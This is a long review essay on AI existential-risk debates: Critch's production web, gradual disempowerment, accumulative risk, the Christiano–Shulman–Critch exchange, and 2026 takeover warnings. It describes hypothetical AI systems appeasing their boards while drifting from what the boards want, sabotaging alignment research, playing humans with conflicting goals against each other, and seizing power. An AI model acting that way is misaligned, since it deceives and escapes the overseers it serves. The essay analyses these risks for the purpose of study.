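By the time people are certain that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, the factories are well defended and people rely on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle. In the 2021 version, people can't stop the companies and die out. In the 2023 version, people must decide when and how to shut the web down by force. At best, the shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation, deprivation and possibly famine. At worst, humanity goes to war with the automated companies, or dies out before anyone organizes a defense.

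Critch and Russell reduce the story to four steps:

1. AI spread during a period when it was useful to the people using it.
2. Competition led institutions to hand control to AI gradually, both to speed up their own work and to trade with other fully automated companies.
3. People could not agree on when, or by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the web could supply itself, its companies had no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and eventually they did harm.

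The first two steps resemble the way businesses already adopt software. The argument depends mostly on the third, since an agreement at any time before the web closed would have prevented the fourth. To show how people could become unable to stop, Critch and Russell describe ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and then have to protect the trees. A society that relied on automated companies for food and power might be similarly unable to give them up, even after the companies had begun to do harm. This comparison explains why a shutdown would be so painful late in the story, but not why nobody acts earlier, when stopping would be much easier. In the story, people don't act then because life is improving and the changes are too gradual to organize against.

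### Processes that do not depend on who takes part

Critch's 2021 essay also gives a general reason why the ending might not depend on the details. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that tends toward the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade that walker to leave the group.

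The essay then retells the production web with the roles rearranged, and humanity dies out in every version. In the first version, software replaces managers before engineers, while in another, coding assistants replace engineers first. In a third, banks automate and so keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose influence. The fastest version begins when a firm releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Developers use the software to set up dozens of self-running organizations, and by the second year some of these are covering the land with factories that build more factories.

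Critch argues that the versions converge because competition works as a control loop, which corrects departures from some condition, as a thermostat does with temperature. Here the condition is ever faster and cheaper production. A company that keeps its human managers after its rivals replace theirs loses business to those rivals. Much the same happens to a slow bank or a country with strict rules.

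If real economies behave like this, measures aimed at a single developer will often fail. Shutting down the company that wrote the management software would only delay the outcome if a competitor had a similar product. But the stories aren't evidence that real economies behave like this, because Critch wrote every version to end the same way. The evidence has to come from actual industries, and Critch acknowledges that it is mixed. Companies sometimes race to the bottom on safety, but there are also precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and competition probably works differently from one industry to the next.

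Critch also points out that a robust process can be good. Clark and Hadfield have proposed a market in which regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI risk. If the market worked, it would protect people no matter which regulator did the job.

### Two explanations of one disaster

Military deterrence between countries is another process of this kind. In Critch's story "Flash War", two countries each build AI that monitors the other's weapons, to deter an attack. Each sets its system to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, each country has people watching the system's output, with public orders to retaliate. The malfunctioning system misinforms one of these teams, the team follows its orders, and everyone dies. Adding people to the decision does not prevent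 the war, because both countries still depend on meeting a major threat with another major threat.

This could fairly be called an accident, and Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make it less likely. But the malfunction was catastrophic only because the two countries distrusted each other so much and had no way to de-escalate. Someone who saw that as the cause would try to improve the relationship between the countries as well as the detectors.

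Critch sets out the same contrast for the production web. The agent-focused explanation is that many companies and systems together destroyed humanity, each playing a significant part but none being the primary cause. The remedy would be to make sure that every one of these agents strongly prefers that humans not be marginalized or go extinct. The agent-agnostic explanation is that competitive pressure to increase production led to people gradually losing control and then dying out. The remedy would be to lower that pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another.

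Critch thinks the two explanations are compatible, just as chemistry and biology both describe the human body, and that both remedies are arguably necessary. The agent-agnostic remedy is much vaguer. Critch admits that more work is needed to say how much competition is tolerable in a given industry, and what would convince its companies that a new arrangement was more cooperative than the old one.

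The agent-focused explanation is enough to place the disaster in Type 1a because, under it, no single agent was primarily responsible. A reader can therefore accept the category without believing in robust agent-agnostic processes. The agent-agnostic explanation adds the prediction that removing or correcting a few of the agents would not have prevented the disaster.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people as well as they have, even if competition is indifferent to people, because these systems could not function without them. People influence the systems explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy, and implicitly because each system needs human labor and thought to keep going. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit influence matters more and is easier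 to overlook, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

In the US economy, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP), and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labor. Most demand therefore comes from consumers, and much of supply depends on people's work. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and because the customer has earned money too. If AI does the work, people lose their wages. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, they then lose their influence as consumers as well as workers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. An AI that could do nearly all cognitive work would leave them few other jobs to move to.

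The early signs might be reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete. Meanwhile, people have less reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through investments or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks toward zero. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities.

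Culture could lose its dependence on people in a similar way. Ideas and customs have always needed human minds to spread, so a custom that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed most cultural works, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts became part of later models' training data. Models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the character spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

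States have needed people to pay taxes, serve in the army and police, and apply the law. This gives even the subjects of a dictatorship some leverage, because soldiers can refuse an order and officials can use their discretion. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to today's rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its territory with machines would likewise have little need of its citizens' money, and it would have less reason to fear a revolt. It might keep holding elections for a long time while its politicians relied on AI to draft and explain the laws.

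These systems can keep one another in check, since governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system can just as easily corrupt another. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If governments taxed AI to support everyone, people would no longer need wages, but they would depend completely on a state that no longer depended on them. The incentive to automate is also present in all three systems, so it would be unwise to count on one of them working well enough to correct the others.

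This could happen without a plot by AI systems or their owners. Companies, officials and consumers could each follow their own incentives, and each AI system could do what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent the outcome, and they say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

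The drift could also begin before AI systems work on their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people will probably first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. Such a team might outperform people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less well. Economically important work could then move away from human values while humans still took part in it.

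Gradual disempowerment is a broader idea than the 2020 category. Critch and Krueger count only extinction, while Kulveit and colleagues regard the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and one that could plausibly lead to extinction. It therefore matters whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A fall in labor's share of national income would be evidence that humans had lost influence, but not that they were unable to regain it.

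### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe. Most writing on the subject assumes what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event ends or cripples humanity. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 weakened in this way, where AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance is almost everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

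The world Kulveit and colleagues describe might look prosperous until late in the process, whereas Kasirzadeh's is visibly in trouble. Many of the individual harms in Kasirzadeh's scenario have obvious culprits, such as the criminals who hijack the devices, though nobody is responsible for the combination. Ordinary policing and repair would reduce existential risk there, but would do much less against the production web, whose companies might not break any law.

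### Industrial dehumanization

In October 2024, Critch estimated a 35% chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that led to extinction. He estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would survive that stage but then gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or all three. He called this slower process industrial dehumanization. Together, the two estimates give an 85% chance of extinction. They also imply that if humanity survives the first stage, its chance of dying out by the slower route is 50/65, or about 77%.

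Critch placed 40 of the 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040 and expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050. These dates depend on AGI arriving soon, and he thought it 80% likely to arrive before the end of 2029. These figures are his personal judgments, not results from a model that others could check.

Critch divides industry into a machine economy and a human economy. The machine economy consists of the industries machines need to build and maintain machines, such as mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. Critch fears that the machine economy will grow while the human economy declines. He proposes keeping the human industries strong enough to defend human interests politically. He has a stake in this idea, since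 he co-founded a healthcare company partly to act on it.

Kulveit and colleagues explain the drift mainly by incentives. Critch gives a larger role to people who accept it, an attitude he calls successionism. A successionist expects machines to replace humanity within the lifetimes of people now living and doesn't object. Some care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else, some believe that humanity deserves to disappear, and others think of AI systems as humanity's children. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are content with human extinction for the sake of other goals. He expects between 1% and 10% of all people to tolerate the process and gain power from it until they die too. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views might spread because the risks of AI are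 painful to think about, and an ideology that presents human replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the discomfort.

Successionism explains why obedient AI might not be enough, since an obedient system will also carry out the wishes of an owner who doesn't mind if humanity dies out. But it also makes the catastrophe harder to describe as nobody's fault, because people who foresee extinction and carry on regardless are at least partly to blame. If the successionists acted separately, the machine economy would still have no single creator. If they organized themselves into a movement that built the technology, they would count as a unified group in Critch and Russell's tree, and the case would fall under willful indifference or, if they wanted people to die, under weaponization.

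### What the argument has to assume

The competitive scenarios all depend on companies and countries losing ground quickly if they hold back, before they can change the rules for everyone else. This is a strong requirement because inefficient companies often survive for years thanks to patents, regulation or loyal customers. The advantage of full automation would have to be large enough to overcome such protection, and it would have to keep growing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption they share.

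People would also have to recognize the danger late. Cheap goods and rising wages could hide it for a time, and governments might be focused on other problems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario around 2049 in which governments keep sending emergency relief to visibly collapsing industries while people's role in the economy slowly erodes. If governments published better statistics every year, this change would be much harder to miss. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, and tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make.

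Recognizing the danger would not help if people then failed to act together. Even if Critch is right about successionists, most people with economic or political power presumably don't want to die, so indifference would not be the main cause of failure. People might disagree about whether the danger was real, or fear that whoever stopped first would lose to those who carried on. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more people lose by obeying a limit, the greater their incentive to get around it. If only some countries adopted limits, the strongest economies might be the ones whose people had the least influence. Christiano, Carl Shulman and Tom Davidson are more hopeful that people advised by trustworthy AI systems would manage to respond.

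The speed of the change affects both how easily people would notice it and how long they would have to respond. A loss of influence spread over forty years would be hard to notice but would leave time for many attempts at an agreement. If it took five years, almost everyone would notice, but governments might need longer than that to negotiate a treaty. Critch's dates put most of the danger in a single decade, which would leave little time to respond but also makes it harder to believe that people would not notice.

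## The case that misaligned individual systems are the real danger

Critch's production web story and *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, are meant to show that making each AI system obey its owner might not be enough to save humanity. But several researchers think the machines in these stories fail the people they work for, and that competition only spreads the failure. If so, intent alignment would remove most of the risk, because each system would do what its principal (the person or institution it works for) wants. The longest argument about this took place in 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, where Critch's main opponents were Paul Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman.

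### The missing shareholders

In Critch's story, each automated company's goal is roughly to maximize production. Christiano asked why a company would have that goal if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as cheaply as it could. From the outside it would look like any other member of the production web, but it would hand its profits to its shareholders or spend them as they asked. Critch's story never describes an aligned system deciding to stop doing this.

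Christiano had the same difficulty with the later scenes. In the story, the companies still secure electricity and new factories for themselves when farmland and oxygen run short. He argued that aligned companies would put as much effort into securing food and air for their owners. The human directors also can't tell whether their company is serving humanity or appeasing it, but an aligned automated chief executive would explain this to them. Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and reinvest a lot. But competition has the same effect on people who trade with each other today, and most of what they make still ends up as things people want.

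Critch replied with a story about an automated chief executive that works well at first, when it meets regularly with the board and the board corrects its decisions. The meetings make the company slow, so the board tells it to act without them. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the other boards would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. In Critch's view, the system followed its instructions throughout, and the bargaining between boards failed.

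Christiano considered this chief executive plainly misaligned, because it kept the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wanted, which is exactly what alignment research tries to prevent. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "almost aligned" up to "aligned". He pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. The result is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so a company that had to make a million independent decisions correctly, with a 99.99% chance of getting each one right, would almost certainly fail. This calculation assumes that one bad decision is fatal and that nobody corrects mistakes, but a mostly aligned system would presumably help its owners correct them.

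Part of this dispute is about what "misaligned" means. If every system whose owner ends up dead counts as misaligned, then alignment prevents the catastrophe by definition. Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, later made this complaint about Christiano's reasoning. Byrnes argued that people want conflicting things, such as a good future and not having to question a cherished belief. A system can respect the second wish, and so follow its owner's preferences, even if the owner suffers for it later. But Christiano's standard still has substance, because a board can ask in plain words for a company that keeps its owners alive and pays them their profits, and a system that can't be trusted with that request has failed at something basic.

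One commenter suggested that the two men might be imagining different meetings. If a few people could correct the system in a couple of days, it is only slightly misaligned, and the real problem is the pressure to skip the meeting. If each correction took a large share of the effort needed to train the system, Christiano's description fits better.

### What it costs to keep people alive

Companies that look after people might still lose to companies that don't. Christiano thought this effect was real but far too weak to matter. In his example, owners of capital save 99% of their income on average, while one person saves only 95%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

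A simple model gives a smaller loss. If everyone earns the same rate of return *r*, continuously reinvests a fixed fraction *s* of income and pays no tax, wealth grows by a factor of e^(*srt*) over time *t*. The economy is 10,000 times its original size when e^(0.99*rt*) = 10,000. By then the person's wealth has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, which leaves 69% of the original share. This person loses 31% of the share by saving less, rather than half, so the example supports Christiano's point more strongly than he claimed.

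The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal returns, as other cases in the same model show:

| One owner compared with the rest of the economy | Growth in the owner's wealth | Fraction of original share left |
|---|---|---|
| Saves 95% instead of 99%, same return | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| Saves 50% instead of 99%, same return | 105-fold | 1% |
| Saves 95% instead of 99%, others earn a return 10% higher | 3,100-fold | 31% |
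| Saves 95% instead of 99%, others earn twice the return | 83-fold | 0.8% |

An owner who spends half of all income loses nearly all influence over the economy but still ends up 105 times richer. Keeping people fed and safe would take far less than half the income of an economy that had grown so much, so the first case is closer to what Christiano had in mind.

Critch's companies fall behind for a different reason. Meetings with humans slow them down, which lowers their return rather than their savings rate, and the last two cases show that a lasting reduction in return does much more harm. However, the companies need these meetings because they have to supervise their AI systems. An owner who could trust a system to make money unsupervised, and to hand over the money on request, would not need them. Christiano therefore made an exception for the possibility that aligning a system with its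 principal turns out to be hard.

The argument rests on the more general strategy-stealing assumption, which Christiano set out in 2019. The assumption is that an aligned AI could do whatever a ruthless investor's AI does to gain influence, and then keep the proceeds for its owner. Humans would then keep roughly their initial share of influence, even without any agreements. The assumption fails if some strategies, such as threatening a war that would kill everyone, work only for those who don't mind the damage. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano thought that competition was most likely to do harm through war or the seizure of property, and that anyone worried about it should study treaties to prevent these.

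### Why a few powers might bargain

Shulman's argument was about governments. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of more than $40 trillion and China had more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. The AI and chip industries were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies, have invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

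Suppose alignment works well enough that a government's own AI will not blatantly lie to it about a coming extermination. Superintelligent advisers would tell the leaders of each major power that, on the present course, they and everyone else would die. At home, the advisers would help the government stop any company or AI product that tried to overthrow it. Abroad, only a handful of powers would have to agree, and they could give up a good deal of growth and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman compared their motive to the fear of nuclear war. Leaders would be acting to save their own lives, so they wouldn't need the concern for distant strangers that climate agreements require.

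Shulman allowed for one exception, in which AI lets tiny firms and countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers can block it. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by months, which makes this exception harder to dismiss. But matching a superpower also takes computing power, which is harder to get than a copy of the weights. The essay *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* similarly concludes that humanity could survive several superintelligences under human control if there were only a handful, held by a few governments.

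Another commenter offered Shulman a version of Critch's "Flash War" in which nobody lies. Two governments hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but are bad at bargaining. The systems recommend hair-trigger threats, believing them to be the safest policy, and persuade their governments. Something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman replied that governments would be unlikely to hand over so much control, irreversibly, to such incompetent systems, and that an AI capable enough to be given the job should be able to forecast the risk. The commenter was less sure, because leaders who had seen a system excel at many other tasks might wrongly assume that it was also good at bargaining.

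Honest and competent advisers would also help only if people listened to them. Byrnes proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not supply the wisdom they lack. Hugo Chávez could have asked the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. He either didn't ask or didn't act on the answer, and Byrnes sees no reason why AI advisers would have changed that. People might also choose systems that flatter them. This objection is serious when the harm is slow or falls on others, but weaker in the case Shulman describes, where the advice concerns the leader's own death.

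Shulman claimed that reasonably good alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk", but not all of it. Even with aligned advisers, the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also thought it quite possible that a machine rebellion would involve software from more than one company or country. A company might release a rogue system that beats its competitors because it spends nothing on safety, or a flaw might spread from one leading developer's software into everyone else's. A rebellion by many companies' systems could belong in Type 1a, so one can believe that misaligned systems are the real danger and still expect a catastrophe with no identifiable creator.

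### A subculture inside each rival

Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. He imagined two rival cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficiency before everything else develops inside A. Its fully automated companies make A more productive than B, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. By the time A's advantage threatens B, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop to keep up. Power passes to people who don't care whether humanity survives, and eventually they lose control as well, even though their AI systems remain aligned with them.

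Christiano asked why the subculture would win, when people who care about human flourishing can also invest to have more influence later. Critch answered that B could often gain influence most easily by copying the subculture's companies or buying shares in them. As such companies multiplied on both sides, they would cooperate easily because they all had the same simple goal. Critch was drawing on a suggestion by Wei Dai, a writer on AI and decision theory, that groups with uniform values may outcompete groups with mixed ones.

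To test this, Christiano supposed that the United States and China each have a widget industry. If Critch is right, the two industries will cooperate better than the two countries do. But an American firm that gave its methods to Chinese firms would do worse than one that charged for them, so competition would eliminate the generous firm. Charging would also be better for the United States. Christiano asked for one concrete kind of cooperation that would let such industries overwhelm their home countries. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained, and that the parts of each institution that made deals fastest might gradually take it over.

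Christiano had the better argument on this point, since companies that compete for profit have no general reason to help one another. But Critch's story could work without such help. B could relax its rules simply because A was growing faster, as the stricter countries do in one version of the production web. The story would then require only that full automation offer a large advantage and that A and B fail to negotiate. Shulman argues that they would not fail.

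Critch asked Shulman to state his confidence as a percentage and offered his own estimates for this century, but Shulman replied without giving a figure. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would each keep loosening control over their technology until humanity died out against its will. He saw at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. Both estimates were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss such outcomes and governments had begun to press for regulation.

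By these figures, the many-sided catastrophe is at least three times as likely as the one-sided one. In October 2024, Critch gave much closer estimates of 50% for industrial dehumanization and 35% for an earlier loss of control. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ, but it suggests that Critch had come to see a failure of early individual systems as a much larger part of the danger.

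### Either remedy would help

Christiano wrote his own story of AI failure a week after Critch's essay came out, and the two stories are similar in outline. Rohin Shah, who was writing a newsletter on alignment research, reviewed both. Critch presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination, and Christiano presents it mainly as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought the story would no longer seem very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either failure, and Critch agreed.

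Critch's essay cites an example by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, that shows how the two failures can depend on each other. Bob uses an AI system to run his business. The AI offers to make the business thrive if it can shape the distant future according to its own strange values, and Bob accepts because the distant future doesn't belong to him. This outcome requires both an AI with values of its own and an owner willing to trade away what belongs to everyone else.

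In 2021, the practical disagreement was about what new researchers should work on. Critch expected technology companies to work hard on making their systems do what the companies want, because that is profitable, so he thought a new researcher would add more by studying how AI-equipped companies and countries could bargain. Christiano pointed out that in Critch's own story the companies try hard at alignment and fail. Shulman doubted that technical research on cooperation between AI systems would help much. He argued that aligned systems could do it themselves once they were clever enough, and that the more important bargaining would be between humans while they were still developing the technology. Shah leaned towards intent alignment for technical researchers, but thought that which of the two problems a person found interesting mattered more.

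### Davidson and Kulveit

The argument resumed in 2025 with Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, finds that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment depend on misaligned AI or leave a few humans with most of the power. He accepts that everyone could lose influence even if the technical problem of alignment were solved, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

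Davidson's economic argument extends Christiano's. If AI takes all the jobs, people will earn no wages, but some will still own companies, land and machines. If AI systems are not paid, all income will go to these owners. If they are paid, competition among easily copied systems may drive their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would then decide what the economy and culture produced, because they would be the customers. Davidson also doesn't see why a small group of heads of state and company leaders would compete so fiercely that they lost everything, when they could ask truthful superintelligent assistants what was about to happen.

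He also doubts that a middling degree of alignment could last. Gradual disempowerment is most distinct from other risks if AI systems don't seek power but still don't quite serve human interests. It would take years to unfold, and in that time people could set millions of fast, very capable AI systems to work on alignment research. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would make the next ones better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the work, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

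In the comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit replied that they needed to say what they meant by "aligned". He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen, and need not leave a few humans in charge, even with AI that is aligned in the sense that it does what its developer wants and approves of, and settles conflicts between those wishes in a way that isn't terrible. He agrees that it can't happen if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson disagreed about the first, ordinary sense, and said that if AI were aligned in that sense, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

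Kulveit argues that people might own the machine economy on paper but have little say in what it does. The British tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the king's name, as its predecessors collected customs in the thirteenth century, but today's king has almost none of the say over the money that medieval kings had. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside a government or a large company to be aligned with the institution rather than the person at the top, who often serves the institution more than they direct it. He is also not convinced that rich customers would control culture, because culture shapes what customers want. He points to anonymous social media accounts whose owners earn very little yet influence the opinions of people more than ten million times richer.

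The example of the king can support either side. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown, and that later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others, so English kings did not lose their power quietly. On this account, a closer parallel would be AI systems taking over a few countries by force and the rest then surrendering peacefully, which is the takeover the misalignment view already expects.

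Davidson's argument also relies on property rights. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf noted that a worker robbed of savings can keep earning, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. If everyone lived on investments, everyone would be in the pensioner's position and would depend heavily on the state's willingness to protect them. One of Kulveit's co-authors added that powerful people might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as wealth and power for a hundred years, after which their AI does as it pleases. As more of them accepted, the rest would have to follow or lose their position. This would require people who care little about what happens after their own time, but not a disobedient machine.

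Davidson tried to build the best version of the opposing case and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that keep more than 99% of what they produce for their own purposes. People adopt ideologies that excuse this and stop wanting AI that tells them the truth, and their leaders don't coordinate because they still live well. This scenario still depends on misaligned systems. With fully aligned ones, Davidson could make the scenario work only by supposing that companies had stopped offering truthful AI because the truth embarrassed them. He found this coherent but not very likely.

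Kulveit's side has not given up the stronger claim. In the comments on *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a co-author confirmed the paper's position that even fully aligned AI representatives for each person "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor". The word "necessarily" limits this to the claim that aligned representatives might fail, which is compatible with Davidson's estimate that they probably wouldn't.

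### Christiano's warnings in 2026

Christiano has become much more worried since 2021. In September 2026, Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe. He now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to help reduce it. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He put the risk for the coming year alone at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

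In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's position as a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless development slows. Christiano thinks that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control such a system, and he hopes that AI systems will solve the problem themselves while they are rapidly improving. If the two forecasts cover the same twelve months, and a takeover would need a system that powerful, they imply a roughly 30% chance that such a system, once built, would take over within the year.

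Such a short timetable counts against the slow scenarios. One of Kulveit's co-authors conceded in 2025 that faster change would be a good objection to gradual disempowerment. If a single system could seize power in 2027, there would be no time for decades of lost wages and cultural drift. But the timetable also makes the 2021 argument less reassuring. Christiano and Shulman showed at most that the world would be fairly safe if people solved alignment, and Christiano now doubts that this will happen in time.

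Christiano's recent warnings also give human disagreement a larger role. As Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano told a Toronto audience that an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If the government tried to shut it down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether AI was causing the trouble or officials or technology companies were abusing AI. People would then be unsure whom to stop, even if the system had a single well-known maker. Christiano also wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during development, and the rivalry would then keep the companies from slowing down even if they saw their own models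 becoming misaligned.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that competition can push companies to deploy AI they can't fully trust, and that better alignment and better bargaining would each make a catastrophe less likely. Critch never asked alignment researchers to change jobs. Neither side believes that aligned systems would automatically bargain successfully, and Christiano never denied that the production web includes a failure to bargain.

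Christiano, Shulman and Davidson disagree with Critch and Kulveit about what would happen if every important AI system reliably served its own principal, told that principal the truth and gave back control when asked. The first three think the remaining pressure to sacrifice human interests would be weak, and that people who could see disaster coming would accept the small losses needed to avoid it. Critch and Kulveit think the pressure could stay strong enough, and agreement difficult enough, that people would knowingly keep giving up control. One of Kulveit's co-authors said the main question is how hard it is to coordinate, because humanity may be fine if coordination is easy but people may knowingly let disaster happen if it is hard.

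## The case that the creators can be named and could stop

How hard it is to coordinate depends partly on how many people have to agree, and several writers think that number is small for advanced AI. If a catastrophe came out of today's industry, investigators could list the companies that built the systems, the executives who approved them, the investors who paid, the suppliers who sold the chips and the governments that allowed it. Each chose to take part and could have refused. On this view, calling the catastrophe nobody's doing would be false and would benefit the people on the list.

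### A short list

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Interconnects counted four substantive providers of closed models. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, writes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that leading AI research is controlled by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Tesla, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few others, such as Oracle and Palantir. This list is still short, though it is longer than the Interconnects count because it includes companies that finance and supply AI developers as well as the developers themselves.

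Few developers can build leading AI models because of the cost. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centers, according to a Brookings Institution researcher quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, including its initial public offering. Anyone who wants to build a leading model therefore needs a very rich backer, who can refuse to fund it.

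The supply of chips is even more concentrated. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, finds that monopolies, near-monopolies or duopolies control several key layers of AI production, and that customers have no near-term substitutes. For example, only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In October 2022 the US government used this dependence to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

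Governments also have a choice about how to compete. The Biden administration tried to slow China down by withholding chips. The Trump administration wanted the world to run on American technology and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Both administrations said they were trying to win the same race, so the race did not force either policy on them.

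However, others can often replace a known actor that stops. If one developer stopped, its engineers could join a competitor and its investors could fund one. Even open-weight models trail the leaders by only months, so stopping would delay the danger without removing it. ASML would be much harder to replace, but even that might not last. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that withholding American chips gives China a reason to develop its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects presumably couldn't afford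 to build a frontier model today, but they show how many people might try if the price fell.

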